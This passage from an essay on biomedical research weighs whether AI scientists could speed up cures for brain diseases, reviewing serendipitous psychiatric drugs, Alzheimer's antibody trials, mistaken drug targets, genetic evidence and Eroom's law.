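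The same simulation had faults. An odour activated 68% of the odour-encoding cells in the fly's memory centre, compared with 5–10% in a living fly. To correct this, the researchers had to reduce one class of synapses to 15% of its strength. The nerve cell that triggers the escape jump also failed to drive its muscle, because the map omits the electrical junction that carries the signal in a living fly.

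Such adjustments can determine what a map seems to prove. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) compared models of fly circuits that used the real wiring with models that used shuffled wiring. In a model of how flies learn odours, the real wiring from the memory cells to their output neurons beat one kind of shuffled wiring when Liu tuned the cells' unmeasured properties freely, but lost by the same margin when Liu kept those properties within the range that experiments allow. Other findings held up under every test, including that the circuit for the fly's sense of direction needs its real layout.

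The Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013, tried to simulate a human brain long before anyone could map one. It received €607 million and involved about 500 scientists. Its founder, Henry Markram, said it could simulate the human brain down to its cells within a decade, but it ended in 2023 without doing so, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Its members did produce a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions, and they began a trial with 356 patients to test whether personal brain models can guide epilepsy surgery. An independent panel judged the project very favourably, according to *Independent expert report*, published by the project's successor organisation, EBRAINS. But Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

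None of these projects set out to find the cause of a particular disease. Neuroscientists have learned a great deal about brains since 1952, but the first premise of the argument from history is about knowledge of disease, and knowledge of most mental illness has grown much less.

### Psychiatric drugs found by chance

Doctors discovered the first effective drugs for psychosis, depression and mania without knowing how any of them worked. Chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic, came out of a French company's failed search for a malaria drug, which had yielded antihistamines instead. *Antipsychotic drugs at 75* (Lyman and McCutcheon, 2025) recounts how the navy surgeon Henri Laborit gave surgical patients a related compound to calm them and noticed that they became detached but stayed conscious. The psychiatrists Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker then tried chlorpromazine in Paris on people with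 psychosis, many of whom improved dramatically. Laboratory studies did not confirm until the mid-1970s that antipsychotics work largely by blocking a receptor for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain.

Imipramine was another antihistamine that psychiatrists tried against psychosis in the 1950s. It did little for psychosis but relieved depression.

John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist working in an unused hospital kitchen, discovered lithium's effect on mania while testing another idea. He suspected that people with mania produced too much of some toxic substance. *The Rise of a Legend* (Fountoulakis, 2025) describes how he injected their urine into guinea pigs and wrongly concluded that it was deadlier than other people's. During these experiments he needed a soluble form of uric acid, so he used its lithium salt, and the animals became placid. In 1949 he reported that lithium calmed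 patients with mania. It is still a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, although scientists still disagree about how it works.

According to *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology*, every new class of psychiatric drug began with an observation in the clinic. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* (López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 newer antidepressants and found that chance played no part in 18 of them, but most of those 18 are refinements of earlier drugs. For example, the chemists who made fluoxetine (Prozac) in 1972 wanted a drug that would keep the chemical messenger serotonin active for longer, because earlier scientists had found that imipramine, an older antidepressant, does this. Fluoxetine is safer than imipramine, but it does not work much better against depression.

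These discoveries show that doctors can find a treatment before anyone understands why it works. In the 1950s a doctor could give a new compound to patients soon after a chemist had made it, and an attentive doctor could notice an effect that no theory predicted. An AI scientist that only reads and reasons could not have observed that effect.

### Insel's verdict and the drugs since

Thomas Insel directed the National Institute of Mental Health, the main American funder of research on mental illness, from 2002 to 2015. He shifted its funding towards neuroscience and genetics. In 2017 he told Wired magazine that he had helped scientists publish many "really cool papers" at a cost of perhaps $20 billion. But he said "I don't think we moved the needle" on suicide, hospital stays or recovery, according to *Mental Health at NIH*. His main goal had been to find a biomarker for depression (a biological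 sign that a test could detect) or a molecular target for schizophrenia. He achieved neither, according to a review of his memoir in Undark (2022), though he regrets none of his funding decisions.

His account is some of the best evidence that critics of AI forecasts could cite. But the measures he uses also depend on things that no laboratory controls, such as access to guns, housing and care. Thirteen years is also barely longer than the average drug takes to develop, so research that he funded might have helped patients only after he left.

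Few drugs have been approved since then, and their origins are mixed. Esketamine, which the FDA approved for depression in 2019, derives from the anaesthetic ketamine, and López-Muñoz and colleagues class its effect on mood as a chance finding. Zuranolone, approved in 2023 for depression after childbirth, has a better claim to have come from knowledge of a mechanism, since it imitates a natural brain steroid whose level drops sharply when a pregnancy ends. HCPLive (2026) reports that centanafadine, which the FDA approved in July 2026 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, acts on three of the brain's chemical messengers. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA OKs new pill for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder* reports the February 2026 approval of milsaperidone, but the body rapidly converts this drug to and from an older one, iloperidone.

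In 2024 the FDA approved a combination of xanomeline and trospium, the first schizophrenia drug that does not act directly on dopamine receptors. Researchers first tested xanomeline as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. In trials in the 1990s, they noticed that it reduced patients' hallucinations and delusions, but it also caused severe stomach upset. Trospium blocks xanomeline's effects outside the brain.

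Xanomeline activates two receptors, M1 and M4. Another company designed emraclidine to act only on M4, which theory suggested might be enough, but it failed in its trials. Iclepertin, designed to improve thinking in schizophrenia by strengthening a different messenger system, failed in phase III after encouraging phase II results. Lyman and McCutcheon report all three cases. In this small sample, the chance discovery did better than the two designed drugs.

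Psychedelic drugs may come next. HCPLive reports that in the first half of 2026, psilocybin, LSD and GH001 each produced rapid and lasting improvement in late-stage trials for depression. But patients can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, so their expectations may account for some of the benefit.

### The amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's disease is a better example than psychiatric illness for critics who argue that scientists can know the cause of a disease and still fail to treat it. Scientists mostly did not know what caused psychiatric illnesses, but they have had a detailed account of the cause of Alzheimer's since the early 1990s, supported by strong genetic evidence.

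Brain cells make a large protein called APP, and two enzymes cut a fragment called amyloid-beta out of it. The fragments stick together and form plaques between the cells. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up leads a second protein, tau, to form tangles inside the cells, the cells die, and years later the person loses memory and judgement.

Several genetic findings link APP to Alzheimer's. Rare mutations in the APP gene, or in either of two genes that encode part of an enzyme that cuts the APP protein, cause the disease in middle age. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the APP gene and usually develop plaques by about 40. In 2012 researchers in Iceland found a mutation that reduces the cutting of APP and protects its carriers from the disease. But the purely inherited forms make up less than 1% of cases. Many old people have plaques and no symptoms, and symptoms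 correlate more closely with the amount of tau in the brain than with the amount of amyloid.

Drug companies targeted amyloid in several ways and failed for two decades. Semagacestat blocked one of the cutting enzymes, but its maker stopped the trials in 2010 because patients were getting worse. Verubecestat blocked the other enzyme and did not help either. Antibodies, which bind to amyloid so that the body can clear it, also failed in large trials: bapineuzumab in 2012, solanezumab in 2012 and 2016, crenezumab in 2019 and gantenerumab in 2022. The FDA approved the antibody aducanumab in 2021 based on a surrogate endpoint, the removal of plaques, although one of its two main trials had shown no benefit. Its maker discontinued it in 2024.

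Supporters of the hypothesis replied that the drugs had removed too little amyloid or had been given too late. Two newer antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, gave this reply some support. Both remove most of the plaques and slowed the disease in people with early symptoms. The table shows how far patients declined over 18 months in the main trials (van Dyck et al., 2023; Sims et al., 2023). The CDR-SB scale rates memory and daily functioning from 0 to 18, and the iADRS scale runs from 0 to 144.

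| Drug and scale | Decline on placebo | Decline on drug | Difference | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab, CDR-SB | 1.66 | 1.21 | 0.45 | 27% |
| Donanemab, CDR-SB | 2.42 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 29% |
| Donanemab, iADRS | 13.1 | 10.2 | 2.9 | 22% |

Andrews and colleagues estimated in 2019 that doctors regard a change of about 1 point on the CDR-SB as meaningful in people with mild cognitive impairment, and about 1.6 points in people with mild dementia. Both drugs have smaller effects than these. Their defenders prefer to measure the benefit in time. Patients on placebo in the lecanemab trial declined by about 0.09 points a month, so the drug's 0.45-point benefit equals roughly five months of decline. USC Schaeffer Center's *Alzheimer's Drugs Deserve a Second Opinion* (2026) estimates the delay at five to six months after 18 months of treatment and predicts that it will lengthen with longer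 use. Five more months of managing their own life may matter a great deal to a patient, even if no doctor could detect the difference in a single examination.

The dispute intensified again in April 2026, when Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues pooled 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants, in *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026). The average benefit for thinking and memory was 0.11 standard deviations, which they called trivial. The antibodies also caused brain swelling, visible on scans, in 119 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on placebo, according to Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*. Most of these patients seem to have had no symptoms from it.

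Many Alzheimer's researchers objected that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or left the market, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The objection is fair, because several of those drugs removed little plaque. The pooled average is therefore a poor guide to lecanemab and donanemab, and it cannot show that removing amyloid is useless. But the results for these two better drugs don't support the strong form of the amyloid hypothesis, that amyloid still drives the disease once symptoms appear. If it did, removing most of the amyloid should slow the decline by far more than 30%.

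Treating people earlier might work better. In 2025 Bateman and colleagues reported on people with inherited mutations who had started taking gantenerumab before they had symptoms. Among the 22 who had taken it longest, the risk of developing symptoms was about half what the researchers expected, but with so few people the result could be due to chance. Eli Lilly reported the same year that donanemab's advantage on the CDR-SB had grown to 1.2 points after three years, though the comparison group came from a separate study. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, its diabetes and obesity drug, which does not target amyloid, had not slowed Alzheimer's in two large trials.

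### Treatments that began with a mechanism

Knowledge of how diseases work has also given neurology some of its best treatments. In the late 1950s Arvid Carlsson gave animals reserpine, a drug that left them stiff and slow, and found that levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, restored their movement. In 1960 Herbert Ehringer and Oleh Hornykiewicz showed that people who had died with Parkinson's disease had very little dopamine in the part of the brain that controls movement. Patients are given levodopa because dopamine cannot pass from the blood into the brain. By the end of the 1960s, high doses were allowing some severely disabled patients to walk again. Levodopa remains the main treatment, but it relieves symptoms without stopping the death of brain cells, and after some years it often causes involuntary movements.

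Spinal muscular atrophy is a disease of infants in which the nerve cells that control muscles die. Without treatment, most infants with the severe form die before they are two. In 1995 French researchers found that patients lack a working copy of a gene, SMN1. Everyone has a near-copy, SMN2, but cells usually skip a segment of it and make a faulty protein. The drug nusinersen is a short strand of modified genetic material that makes cells include the segment. Doctors inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord every four months. In the main trial, 51% of treated infants reached new milestones such as sitting or controlling their heads, and none of the untreated infants did. The FDA approved the drug in 2016. In a study of 25 infants who started treatment before they had symptoms, all were alive about five years later and 23 could walk on their own.

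Migraine research took a similar route with more modest results. In 1990 scientists found that levels of CGRP, a small signalling molecule, rise in the blood leaving the head during a migraine, and others later triggered attacks by injecting it. Antibodies that block CGRP or its receptor reached patients in 2018. In a typical trial, people who began with about 8 migraine days a month had 3 to 4 fewer on the antibody and about 2 fewer on placebo.

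The newest success, the painkiller suzetrigine, goes back to the currents that Hodgkin and Huxley measured. It blocks Nav1.8, a sodium channel found in pain-sensing nerves but hardly in the brain, so it should not cause addiction as opioids do. The FDA approved it for short-term pain in January 2025, and *Reviewing Significant FDA Psychiatry Approvals in 2025* (Psychiatric News, 2025) counts the approval among the year's notable decisions. After surgery, it relieved pain better than placebo but no better than a common opioid combination. In a phase II trial for sciatica, patients on placebo improved about as much as those on the drug. Companies had earlier put more hope in a related channel, Nav1.7, because people born without it feel no pain, but the drugs they made against it failed.

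For each of these four treatments, researchers knew which molecule to raise or block, and they could get a drug to it. The migraine antibodies and suzetrigine act mainly outside the brain, nusinersen goes straight into the spinal fluid, and levodopa uses one of the brain's own transport systems. Trials could also measure the benefit within hours, weeks or months. None of them required a theory of how the brain produces thought or emotion.

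A single known cause helps in developing a treatment, but it is neither necessary nor enough. Migraine can be treated even though it has many causes. Researchers identified the faulty gene that causes Huntington's disease in 1993, but thirty years later doctors still had no approved drug that slowed the disease. Tominersen, a drug tested for Huntington's, is the same kind of drug as nusinersen and is injected in the same way. It lowers the harmful protein, but its maker stopped giving it in a large trial in 2021 because patients on it did no better than those on placebo, and patients who received frequent doses did worse.

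### Is there a trend to extrapolate?

Dementia incidence, like cancer mortality, has a downward trend that a forecaster can extend, though smoking accounts for much of the cancer trend. Wolters and colleagues combined studies from Europe and North America in 2020 and found that the rate of new dementia cases at a given age had fallen by about 13% per decade since the late 1980s. If that continued, the rate would halve in 50 years and drop by three quarters in 100. But no drug contributed to the fall, which researchers credit, with some uncertainty, to better education and healthier hearts and blood vessels. AI scientists could not speed up this trend just by finding drugs faster. The number of people with dementia is still growing because populations are ageing.

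Severe mental illness has no such trend. The American suicide rate rose from 10.9 per 100,000 people in 2002 to 13.3 in 2015, the years Insel was in office, and was about 14 in 2023. Worldwide, the rate fell by almost 40% between 1990 and 2021, but bans on highly toxic pesticides explain part of the decline, and few researchers would credit new drugs. A 2013 review of 50 studies by Jääskeläinen and colleagues found that about one in seven patients with schizophrenia recovered, with no sign that the share had risen over the decades.

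Amodei's method of compressing a century of progress into a decade therefore has little progress to compress in schizophrenia. Anyone forecasting a cure has to assume that AI scientists will first find a cause that nobody yet knows. Spinal muscular atrophy has a far simpler cause than schizophrenia probably does, and human researchers still took 21 years to get from finding the gene to an approved drug.

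## Why does knowing a mechanism so often fail to yield a treatment?

Scientists have had detailed knowledge of Huntington's disease and Alzheimer's for three decades but have not found a cure for either. Such failures have at least four possible explanations. Scientists may know the parts of a system but not how they work together. They may be wrong about which part matters. They may be right, but nobody has acted on what they found. Or they may know what happens in cells and mice but not what a drug will do in a patient. An AI scientist could help much more with some of these problems than with others.

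### A broken radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) complained that in the study of apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, "the more facts we learn the less we understand". Cancer can develop when this process fails, so drug makers hoped to restore it. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers on apoptosis a year, but models that had once seemed complete were failing. An older colleague told Lazebnik that the same thing had happened in every field he had seen.

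To find out what was going wrong, Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. They know only that the box should play music. They buy a large supply of working radios, open them, and sort the components by shape and colour. Then they remove one component at a time and note which radios stop playing. One researcher shows that the radio needs its long metal aerial. Another shows that it needs a graphite part instead, and they argue until a third finds the switch that selects between the two. They end up with a complete list of the components, their connections, and what happens when each component is missing.

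With this list, biologists can repair a radio that has one burnt-out part, but probably not one whose parts are all intact but badly tuned, because the tuning doesn't show in how the parts look or connect. An engineer could repair both, because a circuit diagram gives a value for each component, and the engineer can use those values to calculate what the whole radio should do. Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a similar formal language. He dismissed the objection that cells are too complex for one, because if biologists' existing methods fail on a simple system, they are unlikely to do better on a complicated one.

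This is a thought experiment, so it cannot show how many diseases resemble the badly tuned radio. To illustrate how vague biologists were, he quoted a typical sentence about a balance of bcl-2 proteins that "appears to control the cell viability". But in 2016 the FDA approved venetoclax, which kills leukaemia cells by blocking the protein BCL-2. Its inventors did not need a circuit diagram of the cell, because those leukaemia cells depend heavily on one protein. Imatinib succeeded for much the same reason, but schizophrenia probably does not depend so heavily on any one protein.

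### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) turned the joke about the radio into an experiment. It applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari game console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them, which is more complete access than any neuroscientist has had to a brain.

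They also knew how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two numbers, for example), stores the result and fetches the next instruction. The part that adds is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A good method should recover at least some of this organisation.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" started with the chip's wiring diagram. An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into types by their connections. Some of the types made sense, such as one containing transistors that hold data in time with the chip's clock. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and nobody could have worked out from the types how it runs a program.

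Next they imitated brain lesions by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. All three games failed for about 1,560 transistors, and nothing changed for roughly as many others. Two games failed for 200 transistors, and only one failed for 186. These 186 do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that only one game happened to use, but a careless researcher might conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors".

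Jonas and Kording then treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse. The activity of a few transistors rose and fell with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, much as some cells in the visual system respond to particular features of an image. They knew that none of the five such transistors they examined directly controlled the brightness. The activity of pairs of transistors seemed almost unrelated, but a model that treated all the transistors as independent failed badly for larger groups. Neuroscientists see the same combination in real neurons.

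Averaging the activity over whole regions of the chip produced rhythms that looked like brain waves, but these were only by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another, which neuroscientists often take as a hint of causation. The test correctly showed that the registers, which are small stores for data, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

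The last method analyzed all the transistors together, reducing their activity to six patterns. Jonas and Kording compared these with 25 signals they knew to exist in the chip. Some patterns matched the clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but a scientist who had found only these would still not know that the chip adds numbers or follows instructions.

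The usual objection is that chips differ from brains. A single broken transistor often stops a chip, while brains lose cells and keep working. Brain regions may also be more specialised than parts of a chip, so lesions and recordings would reveal more. And neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one ability, whereas a video game uses many parts of the chip together. Jonas and Kording concede much of this. They call their use of the methods naive and say the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. But they point out that the chip should be far easier to understand than a brain, since it has one type of part and no randomness.

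For anyone who cares about treatments, a stronger objection seems to be that doctors don't always need the kind of understanding Jonas and Kording were looking for. In 1990 Hagai Bergman, Thomas Wichmann and Mahlon DeLong destroyed a small region deep in the brains of monkeys that had a drug-induced form of Parkinson's disease, and the animals moved much better. Surgeons now treat many patients by stimulating the same region with an electrode. The treatment came from that lesion experiment, and it worked without an account of what the region computes.

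The chip is a difficult example for critics of AI forecasts, because Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want but lacked ideas and methods. They thought better theories were the most obvious thing that could have helped. If they had known that a processor contains adders, for example, they could have searched for them. An AI scientist might supply such theories, or might not even need them if it learned to predict a drug's effect without explaining it.

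Data are harder to get from living tissue. *A dynamical perspective*, a 2024 review of research on gene activity in single cells, compares the field to the study of the chip because it has many findings but no satisfying account of how genes control one another. The remedies it proposes include new measurements that follow cells over time. Lazebnik's engineer has the same problem, since a circuit diagram without component values would not be enough to tune the radio. An AI scientist could write the equations for a cell, but someone would still have to measure the numbers that go into them.

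### The wrong target

A drug developer can also have a clear but false account of how a drug works. In *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) tested cancer drugs at various stages of clinical testing. *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* reports that they tested ten drugs aimed at six proteins. Researchers believed that cancer cells needed five of the proteins to survive. The sixth, caspase-3, helps carry out apoptosis, and the drug PAC-1 was supposed to activate it.

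Much of the earlier evidence came from RNA interference, which uses short pieces of RNA to lower the amount of a protein. Lin and colleagues instead used CRISPR to disable the gene, so that the cells could not make the working protein at all. If cancer cells need a protein, they should stop growing without it. And if a drug kills cells by acting on that protein, it should not harm cells that lack it.

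Neither prediction came true. The cancer cells grew without the proteins they supposedly needed, and all ten drugs still killed cells that lacked the supposed target, as The Hospitalist reported, so the drugs must have been acting on something else. To find out what one of them, OTS964, was acting on, the team grew cancer cells in its presence until some became resistant, then looked for the mutation that protected them. The mutation was in CDK11, a protein that cells need to divide, not in PBK, the drug's official target.

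The same laboratory, led by Jason Sheltzer, had earlier found this problem with a protein called MELK, whose inhibitor was already in clinical trials. *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* (2017) reported that all 13 cancer cell lines tested grew without MELK. The error probably came from RNA interference, which often lowers levels of proteins other than the intended one. In one earlier search for genes that control cell division, the RNAs used to identify all 34 top candidates had lowered the same unintended protein. A separate study, *MELK is not necessary for the proliferation of basal-like breast cancer cells*, also found no significant difference in growth after deleting the gene.

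Lin and colleagues note that 97% of the drug-cancer pairings that enter trials never reach approval. Ten drugs are too few to show how many of those failures come from a mistaken target, and they were not a random sample. The experiments also used long-established cell lines, which may not behave like tumours in patients. Still, a mistaken target does practical harm, because doctors who do not know what a drug acts on cannot pick out the patients whose tumours depend on that target. Correcting the mistake can help. *Targeting CDK11 in Rhabdoid Tumor of the Kidney* (2026) reports that OTS964 slowed the growth of cells from a rare kidney cancer and lengthened the lives of mice with such tumours.

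For the argument from history, this means some of the apparent growth in mechanistic knowledge never happened. An AI scientist trained on the published papers would have learned the false claim about MELK along with the true ones. But a good one might have noticed that much of the evidence came from a technique with a known flaw, and asked for an experiment that deleted the gene. That experiment needs only cells in a dish, and CRISPR had been available for it since about 2013, so better judgement could have exposed the error before any patient took the drug.

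### Knowledge that nobody used

Even a correct target yields no treatment until someone tests a drug on it. *The clinical trials puzzle* (Vasan, Morselli Gysi and Barabási, 2023) analyzed 356,403 clinical trials from 1975 to 2020 and found that over 96% focused on targets that earlier trials had already tested. The drugs in these trials acted on only 12% of all human proteins, and on 22% of those that a drug could plausibly act on. The paper estimates that testing all of these plausible targets would take 170 years at the current pace.

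They also found that a known link to a disease roughly doubled the odds that a protein would enter a trial as the target of a new drug. If ten drugs already targeted the protein, the odds of another were about eight times higher. Drug makers seem to be influenced more by each other's choice of targets than by the biology.

However, the finding that 96% of trials tested old targets is less damning than it sounds. The analysis of targets covers about 110,500 drug trials, and half of all the trials tested only drugs that regulators had already approved. Vasan and colleagues also count proteins that break down or transport drugs as targets, and four of these proteins appear in 66% of the trials. They report that their findings hold for intended targets alone, but the more basic problem is that a promising target needs many trials. Suppose that each new target led to 25 trials on average. Only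 the first would count as new, so 96% of trials would test an old target even if the industry were eager to explore new ones.

The neglect starts well before the trials. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) reports that most papers about human genes still concern genes that were already popular before the Human Genome Project finished in 2003. Modern experiments measure thousands of genes and regularly link obscure ones to disease, but when scientists write up the results, they tend to drop the obscure genes and discuss the familiar ones. Papers on neglected genes may even be cited more, so a lack of interest among readers doesn't explain this.

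An AI scientist could follow up every gene in such an experiment, because reading and analysis would take it little effort, but it is less certain that this would lead to new drugs. Companies have good reasons to return to an old target, as they already know that a drug can reach it and roughly what side effects to expect. They would not run more trials because of a longer list of untried proteins unless they had some reason to think those proteins were more promising.

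### Choosing a target or watching for an effect

Mechanistic knowledge may also be the wrong kind of knowledge for finding drugs. Developers can start from a target and look for a compound that acts on it, or they can test compounds in cells, animals or people and keep the ones with a useful effect, even if nobody knows why they work. Researchers found chlorpromazine and lithium the second way. If knowing the mechanism helps much, drugs that started from a target should have done better since.

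In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony studied 75 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008 and that were the first to work in their particular way. Of the 50 small molecules, 28 were discovered by watching for effects and 17 by starting from a chosen target, even though the industry was then concentrating on targets. The other 25 drugs were biologics, mostly antibodies and other proteins. *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann, 2014), by contrast, traced 78 of the 113 such drugs approved between 1999 and 2013 to a chosen target and only 33 to effects.

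Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams classify drugs. Eder and colleagues count biologics as drugs with a chosen target, which is reasonable because developers usually design an antibody to bind a particular protein. If Swinney and Anthony had done the same, target-based discoveries would have outnumbered phenotypic ones in their data too, by 42 to 28. The two teams also define "phenotypic screening" differently. Swinney and Anthony use it for nearly any discovery that began with an effect, while Eder and colleagues reserve it for tests of many compounds, mostly picked at random, and find only eight drugs discovered that way. Another 25 began with a compound whose effects people already knew, such as the active ingredient of a medicinal plant.

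The later count also includes five more years, when regulators approved many drugs found by starting from a chosen target. Eder and colleagues found a median of 22 years between the first key publication and approval. Most of the tools for working with targets, such as gene cloning and rapid automated testing, matured between 1985 and 2000, so few of the drugs they made possible could have reached patients by 2008. Swinney and Anthony considered such a delay but saw no strong sign of it in their ten years of data.

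Their results by disease, reproduced in the Italian lecture slides *Come vengono scoperti i nuovi farmaci?*, are more informative than the totals. For the brain and nervous system, seven small molecules were found by watching for effects and one by starting from a chosen target. For cancer, three were found by watching for effects and five by starting from a target. These numbers are small, but they fit what happened in the two fields. Oncologists often knew which protein was driving a tumour, while psychiatrists had no comparable knowledge and did better by noticing what helped.

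Neither team could say how many projects of each kind had failed. If companies spent nine tenths of their money on projects that began with a chosen target, 78 of the 113 drugs would be a poor return. But watching for effects works only to the extent that the cells or animals resemble patients.

### Evidence from human genes

Human genetics avoids that weakness because the evidence comes from people. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues studied Americans born with one broken copy of the gene PCSK9. Among Black participants, carriers had 28% less "bad" cholesterol and 88% less coronary heart disease than non-carriers. Being born with the broken copy was, in effect, a lifelong test of a drug that blocks the PCSK9 protein. Such drugs reached the market in 2015, only 12 years after researchers linked the gene to cholesterol.

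Few genes have worked out so well, but there is a general pattern. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, assembled 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease that drug developers had worked on since 2000. A pair had genetic support if variants in the target's gene were associated with the same disease or a very similar one. They then calculated a ratio for the pairs that had entered human trials:

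relative success = share of supported pairs that reached the market ÷ share of unsupported pairs that did

The ratio was 2.6, and it rose to 3.7 when the evidence came from single-gene disorders, where researchers can usually be sure which gene is responsible. Most of the advantage appeared in phases II and III, when trials test whether a drug works. This is what one would expect if many drugs fail because their target matters little to the disease in people.

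About 10% of programmes that enter human trials succeed, and about 7% of programmes have genetic support. Since programmes with genetic support succeed 2.6 times as often as those without it, these figures imply a success rate of roughly 23% with support and 9% without. So even with good evidence that a gene matters, about three in four programmes fail.

The estimate is also retrospective, because most of the genetic evidence emerged after the drug programmes had begun. It is therefore unclear how much a company would gain by choosing targets with genetic support. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* raised this caution about earlier versions of the estimate. Moreover, most genes linked to a disease do not lead to a drug. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that 4 of the 19 genes behind inherited forms were targets of approved drugs,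 compared with only 3 of the 862 additional genes found in large population studies.

Minikel and colleagues also provide much better evidence of unused knowledge than the 96% figure. They identified 1,147 proteins that had been the target of a drug in human trials and had genetic support for at least one disease. Developers had tried a drug against a genetically supported disease for only 373 of them. Chemists had already made compounds that act on each of these proteins, so the gap cannot be explained by the proteins being undruggable. Some of the compounds may have the wrong effect, though, by blocking a protein that patients need more of, and the analysis could not account for this. Developers are also not catching up quickly, since genetic evidence supports 4.8% of active programmes and 4.2% of abandoned ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

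### What better reasoning could fix

An AI scientist could start with those neglected pairings today. It could compare the genetic data with what each drug does, discard the drugs that act in the wrong direction and rank the rest. Rechecking doubtful targets is nearly as promising, because the experiments take weeks or months and need no patients. If every programme had genetic support and the ratio of 2.6 held, the overall success rate would rise from 10% to about 23%. That is well above the 12% that Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, hopes for, but it is still only a little over a twofold gain, and the best-supported targets would probably run out first.

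It is harder to say how much an AI scientist would help us understand whole systems. Better ideas might have been enough to understand the chip, but nobody can record every cell in a living brain or switch parts of it off at will, so ideas and measurements would have to improve together.

The third premise of the argument from history is that a lack of knowledge was not what limited cures. Most of the evidence here goes against this premise. Developers often did not know whether changing a particular protein would help a particular group of patients. Better reasoning would have given them some of that knowledge. The rest has to come from new measurements in people, such as larger genetic studies, repeated samples from patients as a disease develops, and trials.

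Alzheimer's and Huntington's show why genetic evidence cannot replace clinical trials. A mutation acts from conception, while most patients start a drug after the damage has begun. This may be why removing amyloid did so little for people who already had Alzheimer's symptoms, even though genetic evidence supported the approach. Tominersen failed in Huntington's, where the genetic evidence is about as strong as such evidence gets. Patients may have started it too late, or they may have needed the normal version of the protein, which tominersen lowers along with the harmful one. Researchers could suggest both explanations without an AI, but they need to test them in patients to find out which is right.

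## Why did cheaper and faster laboratory tools not make new drugs cheaper?

From the 1970s onwards, drug companies sped up much of the work that comes before tests in patients by replacing slow handwork with machines, and the cost of many laboratory steps collapsed. Over the same decades, their spending on each new drug kept rising. This is the closest past test of the forecast, because here too a large part of research became far cheaper while trials in patients stayed slow.

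### A billion times faster, a hundred times dearer

The new tools covered most of the path from gene to compound. Sequencing machines read DNA. X-ray crystallography reveals a protein's shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays, which helps chemists design a compound that fits. In combinatorial chemistry, chemists join building blocks in every possible combination, so 100 choices at each of three positions yield a million compounds. In high-throughput screening, robots put a different compound into each of thousands of tiny wells, add the target protein, and record which wells react. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite these gains, measured up to about 2012:

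| Task | Gain | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing DNA | More than a billion times faster | Since the 1970s |
| Making drug-like compounds | About 800 times as many per chemist per year | 1980s and 1990s |
| Working out a protein's structure | At least 1,000 times fewer hours of work | About 50 years |
| Testing a library of compounds on a protein | One tenth of the cost | Since the mid-1990s |

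Drug Target Review gives even larger figures, ten billion times for sequencing and ten thousand times for crystallography.

In 2012 Jack Scannell, a neuroscientist turned investment analyst, and three colleagues compared such gains with the drug industry's output. They found that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. At that rate, the same inflation-adjusted spending produced about a hundredth as many new drugs in 2010 as in 1950. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling backwards the name of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

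The cost per new drug rose because companies spent far more on research while producing new drugs at about the same rate. Munos (2009) examined the roughly 1,200 drugs approved since 1950 and found that companies' output had stayed essentially constant, despite many attempts to raise it. In 2019 the industry spent $83 billion on research and development, about ten times its yearly spending in the 1980s, adjusted for inflation, according to the US Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*.

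### Four proposed causes

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes in 2012. They called one the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles, whose records were free and never grew stale. A new drug has to compete in this way with every good old one, because a drug whose patent has expired works as well as before and often costs a tenth as much. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* notes that generics, the cheap copies of such drugs, have grown from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% today. Companies therefore turn to the diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat.

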